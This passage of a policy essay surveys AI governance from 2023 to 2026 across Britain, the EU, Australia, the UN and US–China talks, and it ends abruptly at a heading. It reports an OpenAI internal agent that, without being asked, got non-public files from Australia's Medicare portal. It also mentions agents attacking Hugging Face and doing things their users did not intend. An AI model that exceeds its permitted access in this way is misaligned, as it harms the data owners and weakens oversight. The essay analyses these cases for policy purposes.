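The House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January 2026, and ControlAI takes credit for both in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). Such debates make a minister answer in public, but they don't change the law. In the Commons, more than ten MPs backed an amendment that would have let the government order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, according to ControlAI, which advised on it. The power would be useful if a dangerous system were running in Britain, but it wouldn't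 affect copies running elsewhere, and American companies train most of the leading Western models in the United States.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws members from both houses of Parliament, considered AI as a human rights issue. Alton (2025), in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*, describes opening a hearing as its chair by quoting Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on existential threats. Most of the evidence was about more immediate problems. Computer Weekly (2026) reported from a February session that at least 13 British regulators had some responsibility for AI, but none was dedicated to it. The head of the equality regulator told members that the greatest obstacle was money.

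In a transcript published by the UK Parliament, one witness called the government's public position "uncritical and deregulatory". The witness also complained that ministers had described the promised bill as about "tomorrow's models, not today's", and feared the bill would be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

That complaint shows that people who want a law disagree about how broad it should be. ControlAI has drafted what it calls a "surgical" bill, aimed at the most powerful systems, and presented it to the prime minister's office. The human rights witness considered a narrow focus a fault. A narrow bill would probably be easier to pass and would directly address loss of control. A broad one would attract more supporters, including people who have never thought about superintelligence, but would give more industries a reason to fight it.

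In its report of 14 September 2026, the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, and in announcing the report it cited severe risks to human rights. A week earlier, the government had published an AI policy update that listed no bill on frontier models. Ministers must reply to the report but do not have to accept its recommendations.

### The European Union's law

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement before Sunak did, in her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She added that AI was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated" and proposed an international panel to assess the risks, modelled on the one for climate change. In the same passage, she offered European start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers to train their models.

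Unlike Sunak, she already had a bill. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The original draft sorted AI by use, with strict duties for high-risk applications such as software that selects job applicants. It barely covered general-purpose models, which have no single use, so legislators had to add separate rules for them while negotiating the rest.

The EU's binding rules for the models underlying AI applications nearly failed. In November 2023, weeks after signing the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy opposed the rules and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The European Parliament insisted on legal duties, and the compromise reached that December applied the heaviest ones only to the most capable models.

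Under the final Act, a model presumably carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. This is a tenth of the threshold in Joe Biden's revoked order, so it covers more models. The developer must do four things:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office
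- protect the model against theft and hacking.

The Act mentions control only in its preamble, in words close to those of the Bletchley Declaration. Independent experts wrote a more detailed code of practice with the AI Office and published it in July 2025. The code requires every signatory to examine four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible sources.

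A company that follows the code must decide in advance what level of each risk it will accept, test the model against that level and give the AI Office a report before release. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. This goes well beyond the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the US Congress, which sets no standard that a model must meet. The code's weakness is that the company sets the acceptable level itself, subject to the AI Office's review.

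Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still satisfy the AI Office in some other way that they meet the Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission the power to enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

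### Delay, but for other duties

By then European leaders were talking much less about extinction. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind in technology, partly because of heavy regulation. Von der Leyen went to the Paris summit with a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, and that week the Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In the summer of 2025, dozens of large European companies asked the Commission to postpone the AI Act by two years. A spokesman answered that there would be "no grace period" and "no pause".

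In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay after all. The National Law Review reported that the resulting amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. They put off the duties for high-risk applications, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

The postponed high-risk rules cover hiring software, credit scores and similar everyday uses. The duties on loss of control and weapons had already begun and stayed in place. Campaigners for workers' rights therefore lost more from the delay than people worried about superintelligence did. One reason for postponing only the high-risk rules may be that they affect thousands of European businesses, while the heaviest duties on models fall on a few companies, most of them American.

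The Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. It may not cover a model still in training or one used only inside the company, although developers who sign the code agree to manage risks throughout a model's life. This gap in the Act matters more after the summer of 2026 because the agent that forced Australia to address the subject was an internal one.

### An agent looks for figures on medical spending

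In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and obtained both public and non-public files. This happened before dawn on 19 June in Australia, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and on 18 June in the United States, the date most reports give. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal or medical records.

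Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI's security staff had documented it by 12 August, during a review of old test and training runs that the company began after the attack on Hugging Face. They waited another four weeks before emailing a public tip address at the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42 am on 10 September. Staff there opened the message the following afternoon. Information Age established from almost 100 pages of correspondence, which a minister tabled in November, that the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

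Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. He told reporters that the agent had "infiltrated" the site and that he had expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman (ABC News, *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026). He called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government (Common Dreams, *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal*, 2026). Pearlman wrote in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) that Albanese used the case to argue for global safeguards, although it had also exposed gaps in Australia's own defences.

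Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, explained the danger better than Albanese did by comparing the files to something behind a fence. According to *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI sau vụ thâm nhập dữ liệu*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh, he said the fence was not very high and the files were not very sensitive, but the agent had climbed over without permission and nobody had asked it to. He called this a wake-up call about technology that develops without guardrails.

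Marles was describing a very small loss of control, without mentioning extinction or superintelligence. Sunak had named the worst outcome but could offer no example, whereas Marles had one that any voter could follow. He left others to imagine the same behaviour in a more capable system with access to something important. Albanese came close to making that connection in November, when he conceded that the direct effects had been minor but added that "in other areas there might be more serious implications".

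### The hearing in Sydney

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned the companies on 6 October. Altman declined to attend and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the committee, called the breach "utterly unacceptable".

Kwon apologised and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent its email. He also said the method had been "not super-sophisticated". OpenAI may have meant this as reassurance, but it raises the question of what a sophisticated agent could do unnoticed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations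 worldwide about incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended.

Kwon said OpenAI had kept quiet because it wanted to understand the facts first and its staff had treated the matter as technical. The company now monitors training runs as they happen. In testimony reported by KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he said this had let it tell New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. He supported a legal duty to report such incidents. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case in Australia.

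The EU's code requires a company to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI took 29 days. The comparison is imperfect, because the victim was outside the EU, the model was internal and a regulator might not have classed the breach as serious.

### What Australia plans to require

The Australian government published its plan on 10 November. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia would have to secure their models at "all stages" of development, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The requirement to secure models at all stages could cover an internal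 agent of the kind that entered the Medicare portal, so the Australian plan may turn out broader than the European law on this point.

Ministers also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. One is to consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm, which would apply when a company's model causes harm that the company took no reasonable steps to stop. Prosecutors would not have to find a person who meant to break in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The existing law had been of little use. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

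The plan does not yet have a draft bill, a starting date or a threshold for which companies it covers. Ministers promised more detail by the end of 2026 and a bill in 2027. They also want American companies to train models in Australia, partly because they think this would give them more influence over those companies. The government may be tempted to soften its terms to attract that investment. The Australian Computer Society asked where the country would find people qualified to test the models.

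### Which route led to rules

Australia was already preparing AI legislation before the breach. In July 2026, two months before ministers knew about the breach, Albanese announced national standards for AI and a new office to draft them, with legislation to follow in early 2027 (Information Age, *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*). He was mostly concerned with data centres, jobs and sovereignty, and said in the accompanying speech that no government could "press pause" on AI (Australian Government, *AI in Australia's interests*). The government's safety priorities, published the following week, began with a general duty of care for digital services (GovTech Review, *Government's AI safety priorities announced*, 2026). After the breach, ministers added duties for frontier developers to the planned law.

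The European Union had done much the same in 2023, when negotiators added rules for powerful models to a bill that was already two years old. In both places, officials were still drafting measures when the alarm came, so they could change them in response. Britain had no such bill when Sunak raised the alarm, and he argued against writing one. His successors promised one, but they had no deadline and no domestic incident that made it urgent.

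Britain's approach has kept the debate going longest. The summits continue under other names, the institute Rishi Sunak founded still tests models, and members of both houses took up the subject after ministers had dropped it. But the government's attention depended on individuals and faded as soon as they were replaced. EU leaders also lost interest, but the AI Office must by law read companies' safety reports, whether or not Ursula von der Leyen mentions extinction again. Australia's attention is too recent to judge. Until the promised bill becomes law, the companies it would cover can still dispute the definition of a frontier model.

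## The United Nations and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei warned the UN Security Council about the AI their companies build. The Council has 15 members and is responsible for international peace and security. Its resolutions can bind every country, though any of its five permanent members, which include the United States, China and Russia, can veto them. Britain called the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea convened a session in September 2025, and France convened one in September 2026. The American position changed the most over those three years.

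### July 2023: a wild horse and a pause button

At the first meeting, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said the world had to prevent AI from "running away from us like a wild horse". He said that risks beyond human control must not occur, and he wanted people to be able to press a "pause button" at critical moments, though this would not commit anyone to using it. In the same speech, he accused certain developed countries of forming exclusive clubs to hold back other countries' technology. The speech is in the official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023). Zhang gave it fourteen months before Chinese regulators wrote about loss of control, and three years before Xi Jinping applied the term to AI in Shanghai.

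The invited experts were blunter than most of the diplomats. Jack Clark of Anthropic compared AI development to building engines without understanding combustion. Zeng Yi raised the possibility of human extinction and said nobody had yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people, and that finding one might take decades. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN agency inspired by several existing bodies, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He acknowledged that the nuclear comparison is imperfect because AI tools can move around the world and leave very little trace.

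Mozambique gave the most direct warning of any government. Its deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, said some models already had capabilities beyond their creators' understanding and control, and that the outcome could be catastrophic. He proposed that governments negotiate a treaty to monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk, but did not say who would judge the evidence.

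Russia doubted that the Security Council was the right place to discuss AI, and Brazil did not want the discussion concentrated there. Brazil's ambassador called the meeting a good start but warned against treating AI mainly as a security problem. He preferred the General Assembly for long-term discussion because every country has a seat there. Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy said he had asked an AI system whether AI threatened international peace. The answer was that AI could help as well as harm, and it listed cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible threats. Polyanskiy took this as support for his view that the connection between AI and threats to peace was "somewhat artificial", although the list seems more like evidence against that view. He also said Russia opposed any supranational body to oversee AI.

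The Biden administration's representative welcomed further discussion in the Council. He talked about disinformation, hacking and repression, and did not mention catastrophic risk. The meeting ended without a vote.

### September 2025: risk as an "ideological fixation"

Two years later, Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science and technology adviser, took a position much closer to Russia's. He told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. He also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress. Both remarks appear in the United Nations' summary of the session, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

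Kratsios argued that broad regulation encourages centralisation, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny and conquest. Yoshua Bengio, who briefed the Council that day, also warned about concentrated power, along with loss of control and bioweapons. However, he wanted substantial government oversight of AI, which Kratsios saw as the source of the problem.

The table compares what governments presented as the main danger in these two sessions. The 2025 column is less reliable because the summary covers most speakers in only a sentence or two.

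| | July 2023 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | misuse by terrorists and extremists | none in the UN summary, which records a call for consensus and inclusiveness |
| United States | disinformation, hacking and repression | overregulation and centralised control |
| Russia | Western governments and companies that misuse AI | lost jobs and a wider digital divide, leading to conflict |
| Britain | disruption of strategic stability; help in acquiring weapons of mass destruction | a flood of "super-powerful AI" into politics and daily life |
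| First developing country | Mozambique: technology that its creators cannot control | Pakistan: less time for decisions in a war between nuclear powers |
| Second developing country | Ghana: autonomous weapons | Sierra Leone: a few countries and companies with power over everyone else |

Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, based his warning on that year's fighting between India and Pakistan, in which he said one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time. He feared that AI would leave diplomats too little time to stop such a conflict from escalating.

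Ghana, which isn't in the AI race, had made a related argument in 2023. Its representative said the history of atomic weapons showed that when one state seeks an advantage, others make an equal effort to cancel it.

### A deadline for red lines

Two days before Kratsios's speech, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. A red line here is something that no developer or government may do with AI or let an AI system do. The call asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026 and enforce them robustly.

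Its more than 200 signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Some employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the companies' chief executives did not. The organisers left governments to choose the lines but suggested several, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without permission.

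Governments can agree on a red line without agreeing on how likely a disaster is, which makes red lines easier to negotiate than a general slowdown. Enforcing them is harder. An inspector could, at least in principle, check a country's procedures for launching missiles, but enforcing a ban on self-copying systems requires access to the laboratory where the model is and a test that detects whether it can copy itself.

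Kratsios did not mention the call in the remarks the UN summarised, but by dismissing both existential risk and central control, he in effect rejected it on behalf of the country with the leading laboratories. China's response was more encouraging but vague. Its leaders say AI must stay under human control but do not name any system this would forbid. In early December 2026, a few weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement the signatories wanted.

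### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's own institutions for AI are much weaker than the agency Guterres had hoped for. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others. The panel publishes a yearly summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, which may inform policy but may not recommend any. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) described the UN's activity that autumn as a major effort to assess AI and consider curbs on it.

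The resolution confines both bodies to the non-military uses of AI. The panel therefore can't study how targeting software might start a war by accident, even though Pakistan had told the Council that this danger was already real. The General Assembly deals with military AI separately. Since 2023, Guterres has called for a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that kill without human control.

The resolution does not explicitly mention loss of control. The Dialogue's topics include safe and trustworthy systems and human oversight, but also skills, human rights and open-source software. The panel's remit is broad enough to cover loss of control, and its members will probably study it because Bengio is a co-chair. Mozambique's proposed treaty depended on credible evidence of existential risk. The panel could now assess that evidence, but it could not recommend the treaty.

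The United States opposed even this. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. American diplomats said the UN was exceeding its mandate.

The General Assembly scheduled the first full Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. Under the resolution, the meeting's formal output is a summary by its two co-chairs. Governments are to look for "common understandings" only around the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027. The Geneva meeting therefore had no power to adopt a red line or require anything of a developer.

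### September 2026: the companies address the Council

Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei said AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if managed poorly. He asked for an agreement not to use AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, ways to verify compliance, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The agreement on biological weapons would be the kind of red line that Ressa's signatories had wanted a year earlier.

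Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Amodei also promised Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe. Eleven days earlier, he had written that any American slowdown should last no longer than the American lead. The two positions conflict if making a system safe takes longer than the lead lasts. Bengio told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race, arguing that their own choices had created it.

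Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, and promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. France called for an international framework. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, while giving equal importance to development and security. His language resembled Xi's on monitoring and response more than Zhang's image of a wild horse.

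Kratsios again rejected a "global regulatory scheme", a day after Trump told the General Assembly much the same. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and limit international cooperation to sharing best practices.

His point about understanding is reasonable, and Clark had made a similar one to the Council in 2023, when he warned against grand policies without reliable ways to measure what models can do. But it is also a good argument for a scientific panel that explains the technology to governments, and the United States had voted against appointing that panel's members. Australia had just discovered another limit of national expertise. Better monitoring might have helped its officials notice the agent on the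 Medicare portal, but it would not have obliged a company in San Francisco to tell them promptly.

Kratsios also rejected more than Amodei had asked for. Countries could adopt common tests and a duty to report accidents without giving any UN body power over their laboratories. Kratsios's objection applies better to the agency Guterres suggested in 2023 to establish and administer monitoring. But under either plan, American companies would eventually face standards that the US government had not set alone, and the administration may object to that as much as to a central regulator.

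### Unequal access or a shared catastrophe

For many developing countries, the most pressing harm is their limited access to AI. At the 2025 session, Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said Africa had 18 percent of the world's people but only 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data. He added that Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for other countries' technology. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Timothy Kabba, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, placed AI in a history that included slavery and gunpowder, in which Africans had suffered from other people's inventions.

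A government with unreliable electricity has good reason to put these problems first. It knows that its hospitals lack tools that richer countries have, while scientists still disagree about how likely a machine takeover is. It also has little influence over laboratories in California or Hangzhou, so in a negotiation it is more likely to obtain computing power and training than a say in what those laboratories build.

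The reply is that poor countries would suffer in any catastrophe without having shared equally in AI's benefits. In 2026, Bengio told the Council that the threat "does not respect the borders we defend". If a terrorist used a model to design a virus and released it in Europe, it could reach Freetown within weeks. Freetown has fewer hospital beds, and vaccines would probably arrive late, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic, so people who had never used a chatbot could be among the most likely to die.

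The reply shows that developing countries have a stake in safety, but they could reasonably demand both safety and access, so it doesn't show that they should put safety first. Kabba's complaint that a few countries and companies hold immense power also overlaps with one of the three risks Bengio listed for the Council in 2025, so the disagreement is partly about which speakers count as talking about safety.

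The two aims conflict most directly over open models. Poorer countries can run these cheaply and adapt them to their own languages, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after its release. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, made a case for openness to the Council in 2026. He said his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions, which were meant to stop attackers but also hindered defenders. In 2025 the Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi recommended another option, developing smaller systems that learn from less data. These would be cheaper to run and might be less dangerous than the largest models, though a small model trained for biology could still be misused.

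### China's offer: WAICO

China designed its own organisation largely around the demand for access. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. China's foreign ministry gave it three purposes: cooperating on innovation, narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinating governance. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech at the World AI Conference, governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish WAICO.

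*China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) puts the number of signatories at 29 and lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 12 Asian and 10 African countries. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed with China, which would make 30. Either way, about a sixth of the UN's members signed at the start, including fewer than a fifth of African states. Countries usually have to ratify such an agreement before it binds them, so the signatures alone do not make WAICO a working organisation.

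State media describe WAICO as an intergovernmental body that promotes cooperation and global governance. Neither Vaid nor Ng and Chan mention any duty on members to test models, report accidents or admit inspectors. Safety could come under governance, but the specific promises that accompanied the launch concerned training and a weather-warning tool. Among the signatories named in these reports, only China has companies close to the frontier, so a duty to test frontier models would fall almost entirely on Chinese companies, while the other governments mostly want access to those companies' products.

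One reading is that WAICO gives a voice to countries that Western bodies leave out. Britain's 2023 speech to the Security Council unintentionally supports this. Besides UN agencies, it named the G7, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI as important partners, and it cited the OECD's work. Most African countries belong to none of these four bodies. Brazil's signature also suggests that WAICO appeals not only to countries that depend on China, since Brazil is a large democracy that had asked in 2023 for an open and inclusive discussion.

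The other reading is that WAICO serves to extend Chinese influence. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argues in DigiChina's 2026 forum that it offers a way to move developing countries onto Chinese chips, models and software. A country that trains its engineers on one supplier's technology will find it expensive to switch later. Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organisations have not been especially successful. She considers this offer more attractive than most, because American frontier models are expensive and many governments dislike following rules they didn't help write. But she wants to see a wider range of members before she is convinced.

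Johanna Costigan, in the same forum, doubts that China would keep its promise to respect other cultures when that conflicted with its political aims. She gives the example of Taiwan, which wants to depend less on Chinese models and is developing its own, based on its government's data, its minority languages and traditional Chinese characters. She thinks Beijing would be unlikely to support this project.

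The two readings are compatible, because an organisation can give a country a useful forum and cheap technology while also making it more dependent on the host. For catastrophic risk, it matters more whether members could use WAICO to raise awkward questions about Chinese models. If WAICO published an independent test in which a leading Chinese system resisted being shut down, that would be strong evidence that it was more than a way to sell Chinese technology.

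George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, a framework for AI supply chains that the United States launched in late 2025. Pax Silica's signatories include Japan, Britain, Australia, India, Israel and the Philippines. The United States is therefore willing to cooperate internationally on AI, though it objects to central control by the UN. But Pax Silica aims to secure supplies among partners, and WAICO most clearly offers aid. Neither group could set limits that bind the companies building the most capable models in both countries, because the United States has not joined WAICO and China is not part of Pax Silica.

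## US–China talks on AI, from 2024 to the Shenzhen summit

No international body can set limits for both American and Chinese AI companies, so Washington and Beijing have had to talk directly. By early December 2026 they had agreed on very little in writing. In 2024 they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a direct line for AI incidents. American officials say the two presidents went further in Shenzhen that November, but the Chinese account is much vaguer.

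### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. According to an essay published by Project Syndicate, the Chinese side called for AI that was "beneficial, safe, and fair", stressed the UN's role and objected to American export controls. The essay attributes these lukewarm statements to a disagreement about what "AI governance" and "AI dialogue" mean. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published by Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons, called the results of the talks modest.

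MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recall that the Geneva meeting stalled and advise both countries to send senior officials together with technical experts. The choice of attendees may have been part of the problem, since a diplomat can repeat his government's position on testing models but may not be able to explain how a test works or what would count as failing it.

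Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited China in August 2024, and the two sides agreed to a second round of AI talks, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reported. The second round did not take place before Biden left office.

The two presidents made more progress. On 16 November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States had already adopted human control of nuclear decisions as policy in 2022, so only China's commitment to it was new. Both governments included the commitment in their published summaries of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having made it.

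The Lima statement is not a treaty, and neither side can check whether the other is keeping to it. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind that decision. If a president ordered a strike because an AI early-warning system mistook a flock of birds for incoming missiles, the strike would still be consistent with the statement, since a human made the decision.

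### A dialogue attached to the trade talks

The governments did not formally discuss AI risk again until Donald Trump was president. He visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and four days later China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) calls the countries the "two leading AI powers" and says they need to promote AI's development and improve its governance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named talks on "AI protocols" as one of the visit's three most important achievements, along with trade and investment.

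American and Chinese commentators explained the planned talks differently. Asia Times (2026) expected frontier-model risks and intellectual property protection to be the main topics when Xi visited Washington in September. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage in AI. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Trump was publicly saying the United States was ahead.

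In July, MacCarthy and Schonander recommended a modest exchange of technical practices for dealing with shared problems such as cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems. They wanted to keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks, because the two sides would only quarrel over them.

Instead, the governments attached AI to their trade negotiations. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on Sunday 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence at the end of a report on trade. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, which had reached its eighth round. The arrangement gave AI a place in talks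 that were already held regularly, which mattered because a second round of AI talks had not taken place under Biden. It also made AI safety the responsibility of officials who mainly dealt with tariffs and market access.

In New York, Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

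### Two texts from Washington

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Trump had said beforehand that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. At the White House, Xi said the two countries shared a responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both remarks. According to Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'*, Xi also said in the talks that the countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. This was the closest he came to mentioning chip controls.

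Each government then published its own list of results. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI. Xinhua published the Chinese list the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of its eight points.

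| | White House fact sheet | China's eight-point text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Direct line | a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
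| Name of the technology | both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | no such agreement |

Apart from the name, the passages are almost identical, so officials had clearly negotiated the wording. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the governments counted the talks in New York as the first. But the agreed wording commits the two governments to very little. An exchange of views need not lead to a decision, and "risks and benefits" could include anything from bioweapons to better weather forecasts. Stan points out that the fact sheet does not define an incident.

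The Chinese text adds that the two militaries want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum would be separate from the AI channel but could matter more if software contributed to a clash at sea. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites analysts who saw no major breakthrough in Washington but valued the new working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating.

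Within days, officials were describing the dialogue's purpose in incompatible ways. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. On 28 September, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry called the talks an "important pathway" towards AI for good and for all, and repeated that the UN should have the central role in governing AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes Guo and reports Bessent's more practical agenda. Bessent thought the talks could produce protocols for AI agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups, and officials could work on both without settling the argument about the UN.

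### "Super intelligence"

The new name was Trump's idea. According to The Korea Times, he objected that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", and said all US documents would use the "much more accurate" term "super intelligence". He also used the term at the UN General Assembly that month. After his talks with Xi, he wrote on social media that Xi, "like almost everyone else", had seemed to like it.

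Mint reports that China neither confirmed nor denied this. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", and that everyone could go on discussing the matter and seek consensus. The reply avoids contradicting Trump without accepting the new term, since it attributes the wording to the US and implies, by calling for consensus, that there isn't one yet. Two days later, Guo still referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

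Specialists already use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any that exists, so the disagreement is about more than taste. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal caused a superintelligence incident in Trump's sense of the word, although none has ever happened in the specialists' sense. A Chinese official who received an American draft on "SI incidents" would need to ask which meaning the drafters intended, and a careless translation could exclude every existing system.

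The renaming also makes the debate within the United States harder to follow. Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence as specialists define it, but a voter who has heard the president use the word for all AI might reasonably think that Sanders wants to ban ChatGPT.

### What an incident channel needs

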